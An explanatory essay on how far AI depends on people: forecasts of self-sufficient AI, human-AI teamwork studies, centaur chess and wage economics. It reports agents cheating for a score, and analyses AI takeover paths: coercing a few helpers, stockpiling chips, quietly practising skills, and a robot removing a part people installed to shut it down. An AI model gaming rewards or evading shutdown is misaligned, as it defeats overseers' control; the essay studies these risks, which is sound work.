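Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, described in January 2026 what would happen if AI systems tried to multiply without human help. At first, they might fit more copies onto the chips they had by training smaller models to imitate the large ones or by making their code more efficient. Once those savings ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers, and put up buildings and power stations for the finished chips.

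Without people, AI systems would have to do much of the work of building and repairing their hardware just to keep their numbers from shrinking. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, estimates that the specialised chips that run AI last about five to seven years. Only a few companies, scattered around the world, can carry out each step in making them. The electricity grid also has many parts that break, and people make and fit the replacements. A population of AI programs could double in an afternoon if there were idle chips to run on, but it would still die out eventually if failed chips and grid parts were not replaced.

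### Fifty people and a million robots

Robots could take over the physical work, but the amount of human labour left in a process is a poor guide to how much the process depends on people. Suppose, for illustration, that a million robots each build half a new robot a year, and that each new robot also needs 20 hours of human work. The 500,000 new robots would need 10 million hours of human work a year, or 5,000 people working 2,000 hours each. If better automation cut the human work to 12 minutes per robot, 50 people would be enough.

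People now do almost none of the hours of work. But suppose they spend those 12 minutes fitting a touch sensor that no robot can fit. The million robots then can't build anything if the 50 people stay at home. If the 50 had already fitted a year's worth of sensors, production would still stop a year later.

The number of people needed would also grow with the number of robots. If no robots wore out and the total rose by half each year, there would be about 58 million after ten years, and at the same 12 minutes per robot, they would need nearly 2,900 people. Automation would have to keep improving to hold the number of people at 50.

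Cotra measures dependence by how far output would fall if people stopped working. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that it would still fall by 100 per cent in every major sector of the economy. Tractors have multiplied what a farmer can grow, but if nobody could do farm work, they would stand idle and harvests would fall to nothing. She also points out that the losses from removing people and from removing machines don't have to add up to 100 per cent. She guesses that harvests would fall by well over 90 per cent without the machines.

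Cotra calls the point at which machines alone can produce anything at all "adequacy". A sector could reach adequacy and still be far from sustaining itself. If the robots in the example last five years, a fifth of them wear out each year. Suppose they could build 100,000 new ones a year without people. That would count as adequate, but 200,000 would be wearing out, so the population would shrink by 10 per cent a year.

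### When AI might sustain itself

In her January post, Cotra proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence, which people define in many ways. She means AI systems with enough chips, factories, power stations and robots to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if everyone suddenly died. They would have to replace whatever wore out and find new materials as old sources failed. They might also have to cope with pollution from their own industry and protect themselves from geomagnetic storms.

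By this definition, self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If AI systems could run power stations but people still ran all of them, the AI would not be self-sufficient. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do odd jobs across the industry and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace. The 50 people who fit touch sensors would be in that position.

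Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She debated this with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Lee's median forecast is 50 years. He puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

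Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even when it works. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunches, and wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but they still aren't everywhere, although he can't name any major hardware breakthrough they lacked. He says Waymo's driverless cars could handle 99 per cent of situations ten years ago, and it proved very hard to predict how long the rest would take.

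Cotra expects the AI industry to move faster. In her January post, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation there by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough, because the industry likes new technology and doesn't face the rules that apply to consumer products. This is convincing for AI companies' own research, but less so for mines and power grids, which have other owners and expensive equipment that lasts for decades. She answers that AI companies could take over slower parts of the supply chain themselves, but that would take time too.

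### Hands and repairs

Cotra said in the debate that manufacturers were producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but that these were not yet very useful. She thinks their control software is the main thing holding them back. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough, especially the hands. A robot can dance, because dancing is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force.

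Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. As she understands it, engineers don't yet have sensors that can record what a human hand feels, so they can't collect the data a robot would need to learn from. She added that robots might manage with different sensors, as driverless cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes. Lee suggested that robots with bad hands could still do most jobs if they were cheap and reliable, and if people gave the world's machines bigger knobs.

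Repair may be a harder problem than touch. Lee compares a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery, and need repairs after a few days. A robot can't heal the way a cut finger does, so a worn-out motor in its elbow has to go back to the factory.

The number of working robots depends heavily on how long each one lasts. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that factories build 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. Over ten years they would build about 10 million. If all of these still worked, they would match the millions of bodies that Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need, but fall far short of the 100 million to a billion that Lee has in mind. If each robot broke beyond repair after a week, fewer than 100,000 would be working at any time in the tenth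 year.

Neither forecaster offered measurements of how long current robots last or what it costs to repair them. Cotra wants to see a graph of how fast robotic hands are improving. She also mentioned Google DeepMind's 2025 videos of robots coping with small disturbances around them as a sign of progress in general-purpose robotics. But a video of a robot succeeding doesn't show how often it fails, which self-sufficiency depends on.

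Lee also doubts that there will be much demand for humanoids. For most tasks, he says, a simpler robot bolted to the factory floor can do 90 per cent of the work more cheaply, provided a person puts the box of parts beside it. Cotra likewise described almost fully automated factories in which someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire people for the rest, and expand. NASA's team called this arrangement symbiosis, and it could last a long time because it is profitable. Under this arrangement, rapid growth in the number of industrial robots would be weak evidence that they are becoming independent.

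### What the workers know

Even robots with perfect hands would need to know what to do. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a certain problem, and much of this knowledge is not written down. AI Impacts notes that other organisations have found this kind of expertise difficult to copy.

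Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these tasks because it would be profitable, and that future AI may be able to pick up an unfamiliar task by reading, experimenting and doing it badly at first. The profit motive is plausible, since AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC can supply. But Lee wonders whether replacing the staff would speed up production much. He suspects that the routine work is already automated, and that the people who remain are there because machines sometimes need fixing.

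Lee's thought experiment is about workers who vanish overnight, while Cotra's forecast is about AI that works beside them for years. Losing workers suddenly can be a catastrophe even if a gradual transition would go smoothly, just as a firm can replace a retiring engineer who has time to train a successor but struggle to replace an engineer who dies suddenly. Tacit knowledge is therefore a strong reason to think that AI could not manage without people today, but a weaker reason to think that this will still be true in 20 years.

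### Mines, cables and other routes

AI also depends on work outside chip factories. Lee lists mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables, and crawling under buildings to connect them. Even if robots did 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone would have to be there to do the other 1 per cent, and the same is true of thousands of other places. Collier raised a related worry that companies have less reason to automate the production of an obscure component far up the supply chain than to automate a chip factory.

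Cotra expects general-purpose robots to deal with this variety. Programmers once had to automate arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned to write essays, hold conversations and write code at around the same time, from broad training. She thinks physical work will follow the same pattern. The analogy is reasonable but incomplete, because language models could learn from the text of the internet, and no comparable record exists of how people free a jammed conveyor or splice a cable in a crawl space.

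Lee's list describes what the present economy needs, but a machine economy would not have to copy it. It would not need most of what people buy. It could also use designs that suit its limits, as NASA's team did when it used 18 elements instead of 84.

In Cotra's forecast, highly intelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her January post she imagines microscopic machines that reproduce within hours, as bacteria do, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Closure would be far easier for them than for a chip factory, because they would need few materials and could find them almost anywhere.

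Lee doesn't rule out such self-copying machinery, but he thinks it might take decades to develop. He points out that people can build aircraft that outperform birds in some respects, yet are nowhere near building a bird that lands on a branch and uses as little energy. Bacteria prove that self-copying machinery is physically possible, but neither side has much evidence about how soon anyone could design a version that runs an AI. The possibility matters for interpreting Cotra's forecast, because slow progress in humanoid robots would count against only part of it.

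### How many people AI needs

AI could need far fewer people long before it needs none. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are necessary to sustain today's AI systems. She would like someone to map the whole chain, from mines to power stations, and track how the number of people needed changes.

The kind of people needed also matters. Cotra describes unskilled workers doing physical work with cameras on their heads, while an AI with the expertise tells them what to do through earpieces. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would not put up with it. They disagree about how many people would be needed. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands could be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs are spread around the world.

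If AI needs tens of millions of people in many countries and trades, it needs something close to a functioning society, with food, transport and schools. That many people would be hard to coerce, and they could do great damage by refusing to work. If AI needs only a few thousand people, they could live in a guarded compound. Cotra worries about this stage because a small number of coerced people or willing helpers could be enough for an AI to take control from everyone else.

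### Whether the dependence protects people

If AI can't survive without people, an AI that wants to survive has a reason not to kill them. AI Impacts writes, "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI). The grid would fail, and nobody would be left to replace the chips as they wore out. An AI that expected to learn the necessary skills afterwards would be risking its survival on untested abilities. Cotra agrees that AI would have to become self-sufficient before it killed the last person, or it would fail too.

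The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and judges its own abilities correctly. AI Impacts accepts the first assumption, but replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power. The second assumption is harder to defend, because an AI that wrongly believed it could run a chip factory without people would not be deterred from killing them, and its failure would come too late to save them.

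This dependence also gives AI a reason to keep the people it needs but no one else, and those people may be a small and badly treated group. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

Even an AI that depends on people might last longer without them than the argument suggests. A commenter on the AI Impacts post complained that it overlooks obvious ways to reduce the problem. For example, an AI could run on a tenth of the chips that people left behind and keep the rest switched off as spares. If idle chips don't deteriorate, a six-year supply would then last about 60 years. The AI would still need electricity and robots able to swap the chips, but this is much less than the whole industry it would need to grow, and it would have decades to learn how to make more chips.

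AI Impacts argues that an AI could practise the necessary skills in advance, but that people would notice. An AI can hide its intentions more easily than it can hide a semiconductor factory. Noticing would be reassuring only if people found such practice suspicious. If Cotra is right about the incentives, companies will ask AI to run chip factories, power stations and mines because it saves money, and each test of its ability to do without people will look like ordinary business. AI could then become independent without plotting to, because its owners would pay for the work that made it so. People would lose whatever restraint or good treatment they had received because they were needed.

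At present the dependence also gives people a way to stop machines. NASA's team noted that a signal from Earth could shut down a runaway lunar factory by cutting its central power supply, whereas every cell in an animal generates its own energy. But the team also worried that a machine could find a way to prevent the shutdown, which it thought would require the ability to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs and alter its own equipment. A machine that maintains itself needs much the same abilities. For example, a robot that can open another robot and replace a faulty part could also remove a part that people had installed to turn that robot off.

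## Whether people and AI perform better together than apart

An AI system may need people to make its chips and repair its power lines, yet give better answers without their input. Licklider, the psychologist who used the fig and its wasp as a model for computing, was interested in help with thinking rather than help with keeping the machine running.

### Licklider's partnership

The fig tree can't reproduce without the wasp that pollinates it, and the wasp can't eat without the tree, because its larva feeds inside the fig. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wrote that no partnership of this kind between people and computers existed yet, but hoped to see one before many years had passed.

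Licklider did not call it symbiosis when the operator supplies all the initiative and direction and the machine only extends his arm or eye, because then only one organism is present. He borrowed the engineer J. D. North's name for this, "mechanically extended man". He also excluded the large automated systems of his day, in which people did whatever engineers had failed to automate, and suggested that North might call these "humanly extended machines". The NASA team that later wanted human "symbionts" to fill the gaps in a lunar factory was describing an arrangement that Licklider had excluded.

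J. C. R. Licklider based part of his case for human-computer symbiosis on a record of his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to track what he did during working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he often chose what to work on based on whether he could manage the clerical work.

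Licklider's sample was only himself, and he hoped he wasn't typical but feared he was. If the figure is right, a computer that did all the preparation instantly would cut 100 hours of his work to 15, so he would get through nearly seven times as much. A faster computer wouldn't help any further, because the remaining 15 hours would be his own thinking. To speed up more, he would have to give the computer some of that thinking too.

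Licklider expected people to set the goals, ask the questions, form hypotheses and judge the computer's output. They would also take over when something very unlikely happened. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot graphs. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but its role there would be clearly secondary to people's. He noticed that people gave computers a list of steps but gave each other goals, and he expected computers eventually to work out their own steps towards a stated goal, as AI agents now do.

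Licklider thought this partnership would probably be temporary. A program on an IBM computer could already prove theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high-school students, and it made similar mistakes. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military importance by themselves before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left 15 to use it, but he said the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative in human history. His predictions therefore give little support to the view that people and computers will always think best together.

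### What counts as better

A person and an AI achieve complementarity when they score higher as a team than either does alone. Many studies check only whether the team outscores the person, which is an easier test. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls passing this easier test human augmentation. In the summary of his paper, Licklider predicted only human augmentation, since he compared the partnership only with "man alone".

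Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answers 69 per cent. Seeing the AI's answers made people much more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI alone. When the researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of birds to classify, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people alone scored 81 per cent and the two together scored 90 per cent.

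Both the loss and the gain depend on how well the person settles her disagreements with the AI. For a rough calculation, suppose her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Out of 100 hotel reviews, both would judge about 40 correctly and about 12 wrongly. They would disagree on the other 48, with the AI right on about 33 and the person on about 15. A team score of 69 means she settled 29 of those disagreements correctly. If she had sided with the AI every time, she would have settled 33 correctly.

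On the same assumption, only the person would be right on 22 of the 100 birds, and only the AI on 14. A team score of 90 means she chose the right answer on about 31 of those 36 birds, compared with 22 if she had always trusted herself. In reality their mistakes probably overlap, because a blurred photograph is hard for everyone, so there are fewer chances for one to correct the other. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it.

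Someone using the AI in her ordinary work would find it hard to tell these cases apart. The person checking hotel reviews notices that she gets more of them right than before, but she doesn't find out that the AI would have scored 73 per cent without her.

### Centaur chess

People and computers have long played chess as teams, which players call centaurs. History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* dates the first such match to June 1998, when Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played six games in León, Spain, each with a chess program to consult.

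The best-known result is from June 2005, at the first of eight online "freestyle" chess tournaments that allowed any kind of help. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two Hydra machines, powerful computers built for chess, were eliminated before the quarter-finals. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. They beat a Russian grandmaster and his strong partner in the final, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

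Kasparov drew the general lesson from this, in The New York Review of Books, that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone. He found it more remarkable that this combination was also superior to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reproduces the passage.

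The amateurs' victory is well documented, but it doesn't show that their process made the difference, because nobody tried different processes with the same players and machines. Three of the four games in the final were draws, so a single win decided the title. Besides operating computers well, the winners had knowledge that a low tournament rating measures poorly. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they describe extensive opening preparation, and Stephen had tested the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of earlier games. They also knew how each engine (the program that chooses the moves) tended to evaluate certain positions, and in the decisive game they passed over a move that nearly every engine preferred.

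Later events in the series gave less support to the idea that skilled people with modest machines would win. A team running Hydra won the second, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. In the sixth, in 2007, a 32-processor computer playing by itself came first in the qualifying stage, as the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*. It then finished only sixth in the final. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) names the winners as Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, an International Master. Rajlich was not a typical user, since he had written Rybka, the engine that the 32-processor computer was running.

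In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan analyzed moves instead of results. He used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to check 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers playing alone. Of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's choices most often, 85 were freestyle. But the freestyle teams did slightly worse than the computers when he measured how much their errors weakened their positions. Many of the best computer performances came from matches with longer time limits, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

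By 2014 the centaurs' lead was small. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) described a tournament in which 30 players could direct their engines or let them play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had scored 53.5 points to the engines' 42.5 in the 96 games between them, or 56 per cent. They had played White, which has the advantage of moving first, in 54 of those games. Weighting the two colours equally lowers their score to about 54 per cent, and a lead that small in so few games could easily be luck. Against one private engine on powerful hardware, centaurs had won four games, lost four and drawn 22.

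Much of people's contribution in 2014 was managing the chess engines. Nickel says they controlled the clock, had engines search critical lines more deeply, compared engines that disagreed, and exploited known weaknesses in an opponent's engine. They also made operating mistakes and used up time that an engine would have spent calculating. One player missed a winning attack by trusting too much in engines that rated the position as level. Stockfish later found the winning move in three minutes.

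In 2017 it was hard to see any difference in results between centaurs (humans playing chess with engines) and other entrants. Ozymandias and Steamhammer's forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* gives one participant's table after 20 rounds of a freestyle event. The two leaders, neither listed as a centaur, had 11.5 points, and three centaurs had 11. About nine in ten games were draws.

Correspondence chess players can use any engine and take days over a move, and they now rarely beat each other. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, admits that he needed considerable luck to become world champion with two wins. One win came from an opponent's clerical error. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that the other opponent seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, and that only one of the other 120 games in the event ended in an ordinary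 win. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win another game, which ended in a draw. In August 2025 the International Correspondence Chess Federation announced that 13 players had shared first place in one tournament.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who once promoted centaurs (human-computer chess teams) as a model for future work, now thinks computers have taken over the human's part. In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), he recalls that the person's job was usually to decide which program to follow when programs disagreed. Zahavy and colleagues have since combined up to ten chess systems in one program that switches systems when one gets stuck. It played better than DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero alone.

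avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, quotes the writer Gwern's estimate that the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade, and in the board game Go a year at best. The tournament record roughly supports him on chess. But chess may also make people look more dispensable than they are. With near-perfect play on both sides a game nearly always ends in a draw, so a partner who improves the moves a little further wins nothing by it. The results can't distinguish a person who adds nothing from one whose help no longer changes the score. Scientific research has no such ceiling.

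### Deciding and creating

Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024, covers a much wider range of work. MIT Sloan (2024) called it the first large meta-analysis of when combining people and AI is useful. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI in them was much weaker than today's.

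The researchers measured differences using Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary. A positive *g* means the team did better.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team and people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team and the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
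| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

So AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger partner would have done better working alone. This baseline is slightly too high, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been inflated by luck. That could explain a little of the average loss, but hardly the wide gap between the last two results.

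In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, usually after seeing what the AI would choose. In more than 95 per cent of all the systems, the person made the final decision, as Licklider's evaluator would. Telling people how confident the AI was, or showing them its explanation, made no significant difference. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. They showed a gain on average, but three experiments are too few to tell whether it was real.

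Creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, look more promising. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the person supplies the idea and the AI fills in the routine parts, which is close to Licklider's division of labour. There were only 34 results, and the confidence interval for their average effect includes zero. The difference between creation and decision tasks is therefore better supported than the claim that, on creation tasks, people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone.

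As an AI improves at a task, it goes from being the weaker partner to the stronger one. The last two rows of the table suggest that people would raise its score at first and later lower it, much as they seem to have become a liability in chess. But the meta-analysis compares different tasks and doesn't follow any one of them as AI got better. The results also varied enormously between experiments, for reasons the researchers could only partly explain. And a team doesn't have to do worse than its stronger member. The person checking hotel reviews would have matched the AI by always agreeing with it, though she would then have contributed nothing.

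A team can't be compared with each partner working alone when one partner can't do the task alone. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial could measure whether detection software helped doctors, but it couldn't test whether the two together outperformed each alone, because the software can't steer a camera through a bowel and so has no score of its own. Vaccaro and colleagues had to leave out such tasks, so their average misses work in which the partners need each other most. The doctor's place in the colonoscopy team depends partly on her manual skill, and a good enough robot could take that place.

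### Setting goals and judging results

Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he didn't say what would happen afterwards. People who expect a lasting partnership often give humans the same role of setting goals, along with judging whether the machine has met them.

Chess suggests that this work is temporary too, because a program can now judge results by choosing between two engines' moves. The hotel reviews also support this, since people lost accuracy by overruling an AI that was better than they were. Edwards sees correspondence chess as an early warning, and expects accounting, medicine and many other professions to come under stress within a decade.

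In a comment on avturchin's post, norswap objects that nobody can generalise so easily from games with limited options and full information. Gwern replies that Kasparov and Cowen made the same generalisation when they liked the conclusion. That is a fair criticism of Kasparov and Cowen, but it doesn't answer the objection. If centaur chess, when it was succeeding, was weak evidence about whether people would keep their place in other work, it is still weak evidence now that it has declined.

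In most work, someone has to set the goal and decide what counts as success. A chess team never needed anyone to do this, because the rules of chess set the goal and determine who wins. The OpenAI agents that cheated in July 2026 were pursuing a score that was useless to the company once they cheated to get it. A better chess player would never face that problem, because the result of the game is the whole goal.

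"Judging" covers two abilities. One is telling whether an answer is correct, such as whether a hotel review is fake, and machines can become better than people at this. People can sometimes check work they could not have done themselves, as a beginner can confirm a checkmate, but often they can't. The other is telling whether a result is what one wanted. If a household robot throws away a child's drawing, that is a mistake only because the family wanted to keep it. Even if the robot learned to predict the family's wishes perfectly, the family would still set the standard.

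If AI could predict what people want well, though, that might be enough to end complementarity. People are often bad at saying what they want. A robot that knew a family well might choose goals for their kitchen that they would later judge better than their own. The family would still be entitled to decide because it is their kitchen, even if their instructions didn't improve the result.

That would no longer be a symbiosis in Licklider's sense. Someone who sets the goal while the machine does everything else is what he called a mechanically extended man. If people only handle the cases that the machine can't yet manage, they have become part of a humanly extended machine. Licklider wrote that people in the automated systems of 1960 were already there "more to help than to be helped". The partnership he hoped for lies between these two arrangements, and it can end by turning into either one.

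## What would keep a place for people whose work is no longer needed

A family may keep the right to decide about its own kitchen even when its instructions no longer improve the result, but an employee has no such right to her job. If a machine does the job better, her employer can let her go. Economists have a well-known reason to think she would still find work, but it is a much weaker reason to think she could live on the pay.

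### Comparative advantage and the ceiling on pay

In 1817 the English economist David Ricardo explained why a country can gain from trade even with a partner that makes everything more efficiently. The gain comes from comparative advantage, which depends on how much of one thing each side gives up to make another.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 letters or draft 20 contracts, while a person can write ten letters or draft one contract. The machine is faster at both. But drafting a contract takes the machine as long as writing five letters, and takes the person as long as writing ten, so she does better to stick to letters. Her ten letters free six minutes of the machine's time, in which it can draft two contracts. Her hour has then added two contracts instead of the one she could have drafted herself, and she and the machine's owner can share the gain.

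This argument works however good the machine is, but it doesn't guarantee her a living. If anyone can rent the machine for $5 an hour, an employer who wants only the letters won't pay her more than 50 cents for an hour's work, because that is what the six minutes of machine time she saves would cost. If food and a room cost her $2 for every hour she works, she earns a quarter of what she needs, even though she is doing the work in which she has a comparative advantage.

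The ceiling on her pay moves with the price of machine time. If the machine rents for $1 an hour, her hour is worth 10 cents. If machines are scarce and needed for more valuable work, such as designing medicines, the rent might be $500 and her letters could bring her $50. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this hope in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, using the common comparison of people with ants. A far more capable being might still trade with ants to free its own time for larger jobs. But people don't hire ants, because explaining the job would take more effort than the job is worth. The same could be true of a worker whose letters somebody has to check.

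### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to pay under two assumptions. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, by which he means that enough computing power, or compute, could do any work that people do, including physical work with the help of machinery. The second is that the supply of compute grows without limit. He doesn't assume that automating everything would be worth the cost.

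Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without either more of that work or an endless rise in its value. Producing energy and feeding people are likely examples. He calls other work supplementary, because the economy can grow indefinitely while the amount of that work stays the same. He suggests this may include crafts, hospitality, customer support and even academic economics.

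Comparative advantage need not leave any bottleneck to people alone. Suppose that only people ran the power stations. Compute would multiply while the number of people stayed much the same, and soon a shortage of electricity would limit everything else. It would then be profitable to use machines in the power stations too. Restrepo notes that this is consistent with Ricardo's principle, which does not require both sides to specialise completely. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, it produces both goods and its costs set their relative price.

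In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output eventually equals *A* × (*Q* + *H*), where *Q* is the amount of machine compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replicate everything people do, and *A* is what one unit of compute produces. Each worker earns *A* times the compute it would take to replace her in her most demanding task. If *A* is $1, *H* is 100 units and machines have 100 units of compute, output is $200 and workers earn half of it. If machine compute grows to 9,900 units, output rises to $10,000 and workers still earn $100, or 1 per cent of output.

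The estimates that Restrepo cites give a rough idea of how long this could take. A human brain may perform between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and all the world's computers about 10²¹. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. If total computer capacity doubled every year, it would take around 16 years to catch up. This could happen much sooner, because the figure for computers is based on 2023 data and a machine may not need a whole brain's worth of compute to do a person's job, just as a pocket calculator needs almost none to outperform an accountant at multiplication.

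Restrepo also argues that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much outside it. This seems to rule out the letter-writer's 50 cents only if workers could get the land and fuel the zone would need, and the owners of machines might outbid them. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if other resources are scarce, but answers that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together would still rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor." But a tenant doesn't own the land he rents, and his rent may rise faster than his pay. Even where the proof holds, it applies only to total wages, so some workers, such as translators, could still earn less than before.

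Pay may do better if AI also does scientific research. In this version of the model, better technology makes everything more productive, including human work. Suppose compute grows by 20 per cent a year and *β*, Restrepo's measure of how much harder each advance makes the next one to find, is 2. His equations then imply that technology and pay both grow by 10 per cent a year in the long run, while output grows by 30 per cent. Pay would double about every seven years, but workers' share of income would still shrink towards zero because output would grow faster than pay.

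People in Restrepo's economy could live comfortably even if their work were not needed. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed."

### The horse and its pasture

In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Tractors had reduced and then ended the horse's role in farming, and he expected machines to do the same to the role of workers. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules early in the twentieth century and about 3 million by 1960.

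Farm horses were as strong as ever when tractors replaced them. They lost their place because a tractor did the same work for less than a horse cost to keep, and farmers could grow something other than oats on the land that had fed the horses. In Restrepo's model, horses would have had the option to go on ploughing in a zone without tractors, but real horses owned no land where they could do this.

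Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people own land, houses, shares and pensions, and they can vote to tax the owners of the machines that do their work. Those who own nothing are closer to the horses' position, unless others share with them. Leontief's comparison of workers to horses is therefore more useful as a warning about people without property than as a forecast for everyone.

People can also earn money from work that customers value because a person does it. Restrepo doubts that this would protect wages for long. He imagines an AI system that matches the best therapists, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human one. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better machine doctor because it lacked "the human touch", and few would. But people don't go to a school play for the quality of the acting, so a robot's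 performance would not be a substitute, however much compute went into it.

Suppose the owners of compute spend 5 per cent of their income on things they will accept only from people. If the owners earn $1 million, the people who provide these things share $50,000. If the owners' income rises to $100 million, the same people share $5 million for the same hours. Human pay would then rise with output, and the cost of a machine would not cap it. Restrepo's model excludes this possibility by assuming that enough compute can make up for any missing human quality. If that assumption is wrong for even a modest part of spending, labour's share of income won't fall to zero. The money might still go mostly to a few famous performers, and everyone else would depend on the tastes of the rich.

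Automation may also proceed slowly, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee expects for work in the physical world. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find that wages can rise during much of this process. For a given amount of capital, automating more tasks at first raises pay because labour remains scarce. Past a certain point, labour is no longer scarce, and wages fall steeply towards the cost of having machines do the same work. We could therefore infer little about later wages from increases in the early years.

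Restrepo describes two ways automation could proceed. If software can do a task but compute is scarce, firms automate it gradually, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful but the software can't do the task yet, a job can disappear almost as soon as someone works out how to automate it. A worker may earn a premium for years because she has the one skill that machines lack, and then lose that premium all at once.

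Fortune (2026) drew attention to another of his suggestions, that firms may never automate much of today's work because it isn't important enough. In the model, firms leave this work to people because so many compete to do it that their pay is already lower than the cost of the compute needed to automate it.

Something like this may be happening in call centres. In May 2026 the Fortune reporter Sasha Rogelberg wrote that US companies were still hiring cheap labour abroad despite the AI boom, and that employment in overseas call centres was rising steeply. A ceiling on pay would produce this pattern, because the cheapest workers are the last ones worth replacing. But companies would also keep hiring if AI could not yet handle the calls, and we can't tell from one industry which explanation is right.

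### Institutions that stop needing people

People who lived well without working would depend on others to keep allowing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that such people could not rely on this, even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that firms, governments and cultures mostly produce things that people want. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. But institutions also run on human work and thought, so an institution that treats people badly enough damages itself. People easily overlook how important this second influence is, because every society so far has had it.

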